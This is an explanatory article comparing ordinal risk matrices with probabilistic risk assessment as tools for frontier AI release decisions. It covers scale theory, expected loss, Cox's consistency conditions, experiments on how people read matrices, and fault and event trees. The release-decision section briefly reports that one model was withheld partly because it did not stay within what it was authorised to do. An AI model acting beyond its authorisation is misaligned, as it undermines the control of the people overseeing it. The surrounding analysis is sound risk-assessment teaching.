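# Ordinal Risk Matrices and Probabilistic Risk Assessment in AI Safety Decisions

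## What is being decided, and how do the two methods describe risk?

Risk assessment estimates what harm an activity could do and how probable that harm is, usually to help someone decide whether to go ahead. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that assigns a rating such as "low" or "high" to each combination of a likelihood category and a severity category. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for nuclear power plants. PRA lists accident scenarios, estimates the frequency and consequence of each, and combines these estimates, along with their uncertainties. Companies that build advanced AI models face a choice between the two methods whenever they decide whether they have tested a new model enough to release it.

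*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do, for instance whether it can find unknown flaws in software.

### The release decision

A developer with a trained model and some evaluation results has four main options: release the model, release it with restrictions, test it further, or hold it back. OpenAI took most of these with its Astra models in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a period of additional evaluations, after which the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of cybersecurity ability it labels "Critical". Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It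 then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model was not good enough at staying within what it was authorised to do. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

Similar decisions come up before there is a finished model to test. Koessler and colleagues count the start of a large training run among the "go/no-go decisions" of AI companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its safeguards. The decision may not always stay with the developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that regulators should have the power to block a release, or even internal use, if they judge the risk unacceptable.

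Withholding a model from release still carries risk, because the model can cause harm inside the company. Anthropic made this point to the news site Axios, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made a similar argument about nuclear reactors in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Critics had said that no analysis of a reactor could list every possible accident. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that whatever a country does instead of building reactors also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too. On this view, an AI developer is comparing options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits.

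### What "tested enough" leaves unclear

The question "is it tested enough?" runs together how large the risk is, how well anybody knows it, and how much risk is acceptable.

Evaluators can assign two risks the same probability while knowing much more about one than the other. Suppose they put the yearly chance of a major attack at 1% for each of two models, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 2% for the first and 0.01% to 20% for the second. Further testing would probably change the first estimate little, but it could move the second a long way in either direction. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate how risk judgments depend on knowledge with a Los Angeles case in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked the man whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no, because he didn't know about the snake. A "low" rating from an assessor who has barely investigated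 is about as unreliable as his answer would have been.

No test result can settle whether a risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes on a risk only for the benefits that come with it. In their view, even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely, and a much larger one may be acceptable if it brings enough benefit or saves enough cost. Some regulators nevertheless set fixed limits on the probability and severity of harm, called risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

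Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, wants analysts to keep the decision-maker's preferences out of the risk estimate and to bring them in only at the decision stage. She objects that verbal assessments often mix preferences with the estimate. An assessor who writes "low" may mean that the harm is improbable or that it seems tolerable given the product's value, and the reader cannot tell which.

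### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick define risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. The risk R is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

To draw this as a graph, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. The running total beside each scenario is the probability of a loss at least that large. Plotting these totals against the size of the loss gives an exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

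They add two things to the basic list. The first is a category for scenarios nobody has thought of, so that the analyst has to give the unknown a probability instead of leaving it out. The second is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. If an analyst does not know how often a scenario would occur, a range of frequencies replaces the single value pᵢ, and the single curve becomes a family of curves. The analyst can then say, for example, that she is 90% confident that losses above a given size would happen no more than once in a thousand years.

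### Scales and the arithmetic they permit

A risk matrix also describes how likely and how bad an outcome is, but with categories. How those categories can be used depends on the type of scale they form. The usual classification, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by how far one can relabel their values without losing information. The simplest type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as names, like the numbers on football shirts. The other types are as follows.

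| Scale | What the values convey | Example | Permitted summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Hardness of minerals; "low, medium, high" | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Order and distances, with an arbitrary zero | Temperature in Celsius | Also the mean and standard deviation |
| Ratio | Order, distances and ratios, with a true zero | Length; number of deaths; money lost | All of these, and statements such as "twice as much" |

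Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

The steps on an ordinal scale have no fixed size, so any set of labels that keeps the order is equally valid. Averages, however, depend on which labels are used. Suppose assessors score three hazards of model A as 3, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and the same hazards of model B as 1, 2 and 5. Model A has the higher average (3 against about 2.7) and looks riskier. If the labels 1 to 5 are replaced with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the order stays the same, but model A now averages 100 and model B averages 3,337. Model B now looks riskier, although the assessors' judgements have not changed.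 Model A has the higher median with either set of labels (3 against 2, then 100 against 10).

Many statisticians think Stevens's rules are too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that averages of ordinal data are often useful and that the right statistic depends on the question. They retell a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord in which freshmen accuse a professor of selling them unusually low football numbers. The shirt numbers are supposed to be only names, but a statistician averages them because the complaint is about the numbers themselves. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores is often fruitful in practice.

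These are good reasons not to ban averages outright, but they do not help much with the release decision, which depends on how much harm to expect. Estimating that harm requires knowing how much worse a 5 is than a 4, which an ordinal score does not specify.

### One hazard, described twice

Take the hazard that criminals use a newly released model to break into computer networks and shut them down. All the figures here are invented for illustration. A small risk matrix might look like this, with ratings in the cells:

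| Chance per year | Minor (under $10 million) | Serious ($10 million to $1 billion) | Catastrophic (over $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (over 10%) | Medium | High | High |
| Medium (1% to 10%) | Low | **Medium** | High |
| Low (under 1%) | Low | Low | Medium |

The assessors think a successful attack has a few per cent chance of happening each year and would typically cost tens of millions of dollars. They choose the centre cell, which gives the hazard a rating of "Medium".

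A loss distribution gives the probabilities of losses of every size over a stated period. For the same hazard over one year, simplified to four outcomes, it might be:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successful attack | 94.0% | $0 | 100% |
| One company's network shut down | 4.0% | $20 million | 6.0% |
| A hospital group's network shut down | 1.8% | $100 million | 2.0% |
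| A national payment system shut down | 0.2% | $5 billion | 0.2% |

From the matrix, the decision-maker learns that this hazard belongs with the other "Medium" ones and can apply whatever rule the company has for them, such as approval by a senior manager. That is quick, and it may be all that a minor decision needs. The distribution also shows a 1 in 500 chance per year of a loss in the billions, which the decision-maker can compare with a risk threshold. The single cell hides this outcome, because the assessors rated the typical attack. (Ranking hazards by such cells has other defects as well, some of them worse.)

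However, the distribution is harder to produce, and its figures may rest on very little evidence. "0.2%" looks equally precise whether it comes from decades of records or one person's guess, so Kaplan and Garrick wanted the uncertainty shown alongside the curve.

### Expected loss

People often reduce a loss distribution to one number, the expected loss. This is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability:

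E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains that if the probabilities are per year and the losses are in euros, the result is in euros per year. In the example above, the company outage contributes $0.8 million, the hospital outage $1.8 million and the payment-system outage $10 million, for a total of $12.6 million per year. Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the least likely outcome. A safeguard that halved the chance of the payment-system outage would reduce the expected loss by $5 million per year, which the developer can compare with the safeguard's cost. These calculations need actual probabilities and amounts, so they can't be done with ordinal scores.

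Expected loss still leaves out a good deal. Consider two other hazards:

- a 10% chance per year of fraud costing $10 million
- a 0.01% chance per year of an attack costing $10 billion

The fraud and attack hazards both have an expected loss of $1 million per year. A large developer could reasonably release the model despite the fraud hazard and compensate the victims out of revenue. But it might be unable to cover the losses from an attack, and if those losses included deaths, no payment could make up for them. The developer might therefore restrict or withhold the model because of the attack hazard alone.

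Kaplan and Garrick therefore call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence". Paté-Cornell likewise regards the expected value as useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives more weight to the extremes. Decision theorists represent this attitude with a utility function, which converts each loss into a measure of how bad it is for the decision-maker. Suppose the decision-maker regards every tenfold increase in loss as twenty times as bad. The attack causes a loss a thousand times as large as the fraud, which is three tenfold increases, so it is 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as bad. Since the attack is also a thousand times less likely, the attack hazard is eight times as bad as the fraud hazard, despite the equal expected losses.

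A decision-maker who wants to apply a different attitude to risk needs the original distribution of losses, because many distributions can have the same expected loss.

### Three degrees of quantification

Koessler and colleagues distinguish qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative scales. A risk matrix can use either of the first two, but debates about "qualitative" and "quantitative" risk assessment often blur the difference between them.

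Purely verbal ratings use words such as "likely" or "severe" without numbers. Paté-Cornell accepts them when the right course is obvious or there is no time for anything else, as with a surgeon or a pilot in an emergency. She objects to them for complex systems, partly because they provide no rational way to compare risks and usually ignore how one failure makes another more probable. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is somewhat different because it has a written definition, roughly that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition describes what the model can do and gives no probability that anyone will be harmed.

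Some matrices, like the one above, attach a numerical range to each category. Koessler and colleagues give, for example, 1–5% for likelihood and 10,000–100,000 fatalities for severity. A scenario within both ranges has an expected toll of 100 to 5,000 deaths. The upper end is fifty times the lower, but people can still check the range against evidence. The objection that nobody knows what "likely" means therefore does not apply to this kind of matrix.

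A full distribution gives a probability for each size of loss. Safety regulators often plot these distributions as F/N diagrams, which are exceedance curves showing the expected frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. An analyst can always convert such a curve into a band or a word, although the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that this can lose nuance. Converting "Medium" into a curve takes new evidence or new judgements about how probable each size of loss is.

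## What goes wrong when risks are ranked on ordinal scales?

Organisations use risk matrices mainly to rank hazards so that they can deal with the worst first. But the ranking can be wrong even when the assessors judge every likelihood and loss correctly.

Many organisations number the categories, or bands, on each axis and multiply the two band numbers to get a score. Suppose that a company's likelihood band 3 covers chances of 1% to 10% per year, its likelihood band 4 covers 10% to 50%, and its severity band 3 covers losses of $10 million to $100 million. Two of its hazards might then score as follows:

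| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss | Likelihood band × severity band | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $90 million | 3 × 3 | 9 | $8.1 million |
| B | 11% | $11 million | 4 × 3 | 12 | $1.21 million |

Hazard B gets the higher score, although hazard A's expected loss is almost seven times as large. This happens because the score depends only on which band each figure falls in, and A is near the top of both its bands while B is near the bottom of both its bands. An aversion to large losses would not justify the ranking either, since A would also cause the larger loss if it occurred.

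Hazard A's cell covers everything from a 1% chance of losing $10 million to a 10% chance of losing $100 million, so expected losses within it range from $100,000 to $10 million, a factor of 100. The UK MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for defence projects, gives the same factor for matrices whose neighbouring bands differ tenfold. The risk analyst Tony Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving identical ratings to very different risks. His paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), is the best-known critique of the method.

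Compression is worst in the top severity band, which often has no upper limit. In the matrix for the hacking hazard above, any loss over $1 billion counts as "Catastrophic", so a $2 billion loss and a $2 trillion loss get the same rating. The decision analysts Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel give a similar example from the oil industry, reported in JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a magazine summary of their work. A top band that starts at $20 million also includes a $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

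A top likelihood band with no upper limit causes the same trouble. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells Cox's example of applying an American military safety standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so severity decides the rating, and the small, frequent leak gets "Medium" while the weekly one gets "High". But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

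### What a consistent matrix would look like

Cox measured risk as probability times consequence and set out three conditions a matrix must meet for its ratings to agree with the underlying quantities. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the conditions using scales from 0 to 1 for both probability and consequence, and green, yellow and red cells for low, medium and high ratings.

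**Weak consistency** requires every hazard in a red cell to have a higher quantitative risk than every hazard in a green cell. This requirement is modest because it leaves out the yellow cells, but ordinary-looking matrices fail it. The hacking matrix rates a 0.8% chance of losing $800 million (an expected loss of $6.4 million) as "Low" and a 12% chance of losing $15 million (an expected loss of $1.8 million) as "High".

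Under weak consistency, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. If it did, a curve of equal risk (probability times consequence) through the middle of that edge would slope downwards, because a higher consequence needs a lower probability to keep the product constant. Part of the green cell would then lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards would be riskier than some red ones. A red cell also cannot appear in the bottom row or the leftmost column. Those cells run down to zero probability or zero consequence, so each contains hazards with less risk than some in the green bottom-left corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

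**Betweenness** requires a hazard whose probability and consequence both rise gradually to pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy this.

**Consistent colouring** is based on the idea that equal risks should have equal colours. No grid can achieve this fully, because curves of equal risk slope while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore applies the rule only to the extreme colours, red and green. A cell must be red if some of the equal-risk curves through it also pass through red cells and none pass through green cells. The same rule applies to green with the colours swapped, and a cell with curves of both kinds gets the intermediate colour.

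Cox proved that a matrix meeting all three conditions must have green cells throughout its leftmost column and bottom row, and no red cells in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. With three colours, that leaves only one possible layout for a three-by-three matrix and one for a four-by-four. Krisper adds that a five-by-five matrix has two. The three-by-three version is:

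| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom-right cell gives the worst outcomes a green rating whenever their probability falls in the lowest band. Many organisations would want that cell to be yellow or red, but the band runs down to zero, so a red rating would also apply to disasters that are almost impossible.

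Recolouring the hacking matrix in this pattern would not make it consistent either, because its top severity band has no upper limit. A 0.9% chance of losing $1 trillion would be green despite an expected loss of $9 billion, while expected losses in the red cell would start at $100 million. The company could restore weak consistency by capping severity at $10 billion, or make the theorem inapplicable by setting the minimum of its lowest likelihood band above zero. Either change would leave some hazards off the matrix.

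### How often the ranking is right

Even a matrix that meets Cox's conditions can reliably rank few pairs of hazards. It doesn't rank hazards of the same colour, so anyone who has to choose the worse one can only guess. The quantitative risks in yellow cells overlap with those in both green and red cells, so comparing a yellow hazard with either may give the wrong order. The colours guarantee the right order only when one hazard is green and the other is red. If hazards are spread evenly over the three-by-three matrix above, five-ninths of them are green and one-ninth are red. The chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%. Cox concludes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, and gives "less than 10%" as an example.

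The other 90% of comparisons can still be correct. Many yellow hazards are worse than many green ones, but the user can't tell which comparisons to trust. The figure also depends on how hazards are distributed, and real hazards are not spread evenly.

They may well be distributed in a way that makes the ranking worse. Cox showed that ratings can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his demonstration. It uses a two-by-two matrix that rates a hazard high if both frequency and severity are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Frequency and severity always add up to the same number. If that number is 0.75, and "high" means above 0.5, some typical hazards are:

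| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every hazard rated medium on this line has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Anyone who follows the ratings will therefore get every comparison between a medium and a low hazard wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

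Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation between frequency and severity to be common, because organisations work hardest to make the most severe hazards rare. They tested Cox's warning on Canadian estimates of how often donated blood carried each of twelve infections. The correlation was −0.81. The "low" cells contained risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000, which confirmed the problem of range compression. But the infections rated medium all had higher calculated risks than those rated low, so the matrix put none of the twelve in the wrong order. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data.

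The researchers concluded that the theoretical problem was real but had limited practical scope in this case. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was mild. It covered only twelve infections, none rated above medium, and the researchers assigned the severity scores by judgement. The damage from negative correlation depends on where the hazards fall, and an organisation would need quantitative estimates to find that out.

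### How matrices fare in use

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied how petroleum engineers use risk matrices. They found 527 papers in a technical database that mentioned matrices, then narrowed them to 30 by keeping only those published since 2000 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and by removing repeated examples. According to JPT, most of the papers they examined coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

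The papers also differed on which way to number the bands. In 25 of them a higher number meant a worse hazard, and in the other five a lower number did. This choice can change the ranking when people multiply the numbers. Suppose one hazard is in likelihood band 4 and severity band 2 on five-point scales, and another is in band 3 on both. If higher numbers mean worse, they score 8 and 9, so the second hazard ranks as worse. Reversing both scales puts the first hazard in bands 2 and 4 and leaves the second in band 3 on both. The scores are again 8 and 9, but now the lower score is worse, so the first hazard takes priority. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* describes a talk in which Bratvold gave a drilling example where reversing the scale changed the order of "severe losses" and blowout prevention.

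Adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them would avoid this fault, since reversing the scales would then reverse the whole list. Multiplication is still common. Wolters Kluwer criticises British aviation safety guidance for an example matrix whose scores imply that a "remote/hazardous" risk is twice as bad as an "improbable/major" one, a ratio that ordinal categories cannot support.

The three reviewers also varied the widths of the bands and found that small changes could rearrange the ranking. For example, if the company moved the boundary between likelihood bands 3 and 4 from 10% to 12%, hazard B's score would fall from 12 to 9, the same as hazard A's, even though neither hazard had changed.

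The reviewers tried to measure how much matrices distort the differences between risks. They adapted the "lie factor" from Edward Tufte's work on statistical graphics, which compares the size of a difference in a chart with its size in the data, but none of the 30 papers gave enough figures to calculate it. The review is good evidence that inconsistent colours and conflicting conventions appear in published work, but it did not measure how much money or safety companies lost as a result. The reviewers also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. *The risk of using risk matrices* (Thomas, 2013), a master's thesis on the same papers, concludes that the problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and recommends decision analysis instead.

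Krisper reaches a similar verdict, listing 24 problems by the stage at which they arise: choosing the factors to assess, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results, and deciding what to do. Some have large practical consequences. For example, ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, rates how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. One category covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. It is unclear where six times a year belongs, or what share of drivers "most" means. Yet Krisper estimates that lowering a borderline score by one step can halve development effort, so a manufacturer has a strong reason to argue for the lower category.

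The total of 24 problems somewhat overstates the case against matrices. Several of them result from the same step, replacing an estimate and its uncertainty with a band. Others affect quantitative methods too, as Krisper acknowledges. Analysts using any method can overlook an important factor, and they must choose some threshold for what is tolerable. They also learn slowly from their mistakes, because years may pass before a predicted accident happens, if it ever does. Krisper thinks quantitative methods handle correlations and uncertainty better, but he does not offer a trial in which people made better decisions with them.

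### How people read matrices

A matrix could also mislead because readers misunderstand it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online experiments that asked members of the public about hypothetical flood risks, labelled only A and B. The matrices were modelled on the UK National Risk Register, the government's list of threats to the country. The register uses five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, each covering chances about five times as high as the last.

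In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. All groups did well on simple questions, such as what the likelihood of risk A was. They did much worse on 18 questions that required them to compare risks, for example by working out which flood measure had reduced a likelihood the most. Average scores out of 18 were:

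| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 7.20 |
| Logarithmic matrix | 7.75 |
| Text | 7.21 |

Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, compared two ways of numbering the bands. Participants saw either the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 or the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times as great as the last. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the geometric ones. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers left out questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the geometric labels made especially easy.

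The improvement came more from the labels than from the grid. People who read plain text with geometric labels and a separate key scored 10.91, slightly higher than the 10.32 for those who saw a standard matrix with the same labels and key. Text did worse than the matrices when the researchers put the key into the sentences. Even with the better labels, participants got only 58% of the comparisons right on average.

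Professional risk managers might do better than the public, and relatively few participants had used a matrix before. But expertise does not remove the difficulty entirely. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary scales.

The colours in a risk matrix also cause errors. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports further studies in which people preferred changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. A measure that moves a hazard from red to yellow can therefore look better than one that removes more risk but leaves the colour unchanged. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

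### The case for matrices

Cox wrote that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. The security consultant Julian Talbot defends them more warmly in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017), arguing that a matrix keeps a workshop focused, gives people a common way to compare hazards, and prompts a discussion that may be more useful than the rating.

One of Talbot's examples is the risk that an employee slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. The assessors at first call an accident "unlikely". Then they check the incident reports, find more than seven such accidents in the past ten years, and raise the rating. The matrix is useful because filling it in makes them look for evidence. The example also shows why a company should not use the rating to decide how to spend money. The risk is still low, but calling a plumber costs so little that the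 company should do it anyway.

The UK Ministry of Defence gives matrices a similarly limited role. Its guidance recommends using them early in a project to roughly sort out which hazards deserve detailed analysis. Later, they can determine how senior a manager must be to accept each risk. The guidance warns against using them to check whether a system meets a quantitative safety target, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence hazards.

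Rough screening is especially attractive when data are poor. If assessors know a hazard's probability only to within a factor of ten, and its loss only to within another factor of ten, their estimate of the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of about 100, so putting the hazard in a matrix cell that wide loses little information. Many early assessments are this uncertain, and a detailed calculation for every item on a list of 200 hazards would waste effort on the trivial ones. But screening works only if assessors send every hazard that could plausibly be serious for further study, including rare and severe hazards that Cox's layout would colour green.

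Talbot also argues that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random hazards, but this goes too far. Anyone who has estimates of probability and loss for two hazards can multiply probability by loss for each and see which has the larger expected loss. The estimates may be wrong, but using the matrix adds a further error by discarding what the assessors knew. His other main reply, that most of the flaws do harm only when people rely on the matrix alone, is stronger. He wants them to define each risk and the scales precisely, and to compare the costs and benefits of each countermeasure separately. But an organisation that does all this will already have collected much of the information needed for a quantitative estimate.

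### What numerical bands fix

The simplest improvement is to put numbers on the axes. This gives the words a fixed meaning, which many of AI developers' verbal ratings lack. Sutherland and colleagues mention that intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. A band of 10% to 50% a year leaves less room for disagreement. If a company puts 20 hazards in that band, it should expect between two and ten of them to occur each year. If none occurs for several years, its estimates are probably too high.

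Numerical bands can also make the arithmetic valid. The International Maritime Organization's example matrix, which the UK MOD guidance reproduces, adds a frequency index to a severity index. When each band covers a tenfold range, adding the band numbers amounts to adding logarithms, so each extra point represents roughly ten times as much risk. Risks whose scores differ by one point can still be ranked in the wrong order, because each cell spans a factor of 100 and overlaps with the next. If every band has a lower and an upper limit, risks whose scores differ by two or more points are ranked correctly.

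Narrower bands reduce the overlap. If every band covered a factor of about three instead of ten, each cell would span a factor of ten instead of 100, but the matrix would need four times as many cells to cover the same ground. Assessors would also need better estimates to choose the right cell, and at some point it is simpler to write down the estimates themselves.

Other faults remain however narrow the bands are. Many hazards have a range of possible outcomes (a fire may harm nobody or kill many people), and assessors must decide which one to plot. The UK National Risk Register plots a reasonable worst case, while other assessors plot the typical case, so the same hazard can end up in very different cells.

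Assessors can also lower a rating by dividing a hazard into parts, which the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". If criminals have a 12% chance per year of shutting down a company's network, the hazard belongs in likelihood band 4. If assessors instead list four separate methods of attack, each with a 3% chance, they record four hazards in band 3. The danger to the company is the same, but each entry looks less urgent. Assessors can do this unintentionally, because no single level of detail is correct for a list of hazards.

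Uncertainty is easier to show. The same guidance suggests drawing error bars across the matrix so that a manager can see which cells a hazard might belong in. This helps, but most of the information then comes from the bars and the numbers on the axes, and little from the colours.

A matrix also doesn't give the total risk, because it rates hazards one at a time. If the categories are purely verbal, nobody can say how many "low" risks amount to a "medium" one. Numerical bands allow a rough sum. For example, 20 hazards in the same cell as hazard A would have a combined expected loss between $2 million and $200 million per year. But the chance of a very large loss in a single year also depends on whether several hazards share a cause, such as a flaw in software that many companies use. Estimating that chance requires a model of how the failures are connected.

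## How does a probabilistic risk assessment produce a loss distribution?

According to the National Academies, analysts building a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) model first identify what the system has to do to keep working and which outside events could disturb it.

A hypothetical industrial plant releases poisonous gas if it overheats. About once in 100 years, an earthquake breaks its main cooling pipe. An emergency pump should then start automatically, and if it doesn't, the operators can switch on a backup pump. The gas escapes only if both pumps fail.

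### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with an initiating event, here the broken pipe, and works forward in time. It branches at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure, so every path through the tree is a different scenario. To find how often a scenario happens, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

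Suppose the emergency pump fails 10% of the times it is needed and the backup pump 5%. If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's any more likely, both fail after an earthquake with a frequency of

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per year,

or about once in 20,000 years.

The plant has probably never needed either pump after an earthquake, so its engineers can't get the 10% by counting past failures. They draw a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. The emergency pump fails if it loses power, its valve sticks, or its motor breaks. An "or" gate joins these causes because each is enough on its own. The pump loses power only if the electricity grid goes down and the diesel generator also fails to start, so an "and" gate joins those two causes.

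If the earthquake cuts off the grid half the time and the generator fails one time in ten, the pump loses power with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Adding 0.03 for a stuck valve and 0.02 for a broken motor brings the total to 0.1. This sum counts cases with two causes twice, so it slightly exceeds the exact figure of 0.097. The tree also gives the smallest combinations of faults that stop the pump: the valve alone, the motor alone, or the grid and the generator together.

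### When safeguards share a cause

Now suppose that the backup pump runs on the same power supply, and that it fails only when the power does. It still fails 5% of the time. But loss of power also causes about half of the emergency pump's failures, so when the emergency pump has failed, the backup fails about half the time too. The frequency of both failing is now 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years, which is ten times higher than before.

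| What happens after the pipe breaks | Frequency per year, independent pumps | Frequency per year, shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps would work | 0.00855 | 0.0090 |
| Only the backup pump would fail | 0.00045 | 0 |
| Only the emergency pump fails | 0.00095 | 0.0005 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

Testing each pump separately would not reveal the difference, because in both columns the emergency pump fails 10% of the time and the backup 5%. Someone has to test them together or notice the shared power supply on a wiring diagram. Adding a third pump on the same supply would not help much, since all three would stop whenever the power failed.

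Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Typical causes include fires, floods, and a maintenance crew making the same mistake on every pump. In 2011, a single tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment of several reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted.

### Where the numbers come from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its 1975 study of reactor accidents, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), as the first full-scope use of PRA. Analysts filled in the fault trees with failure records for pumps, pipes and valves, and with estimates of how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes. Reactors had not been running long enough to supply all these records, so the analysts also used data from other industries.

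The NRC later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) thought that using outside data was the best anyone could have done, although a valve's record in ordinary service may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a reactor accident.

Even one recorded failure can be enough for a rough estimate. Reactors have a shutdown system that quickly inserts control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. NRC staff knew of one test, at a reactor in Germany, that found this system out of order. They had records covering 659 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), which gives a failure rate of 1/659, or about 0.0015 per reactor-year. If operators test the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, or 1/26 of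 a year. The chance that the system is out of order when needed is therefore about 0.0015/26, or 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times higher than the estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Where there were no suitable records, the analysts used engineers' judgement. Lewis and colleagues defended this as necessary, and pointed out that the final betting odds in horse races match the results remarkably well over time. But bettors have seen thousands of races. The reviewers were more worried about judgements on events no one had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel, the steel container around the core.

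A consequence model then estimates the damage from each scenario. For a reactor accident, the damage depends mainly on how much radioactive material escapes, where the weather carries it, and how many people are in its path. The 1975 analysts calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of these factors, using weather records, census data, and evidence on how quickly people had evacuated in other emergencies.

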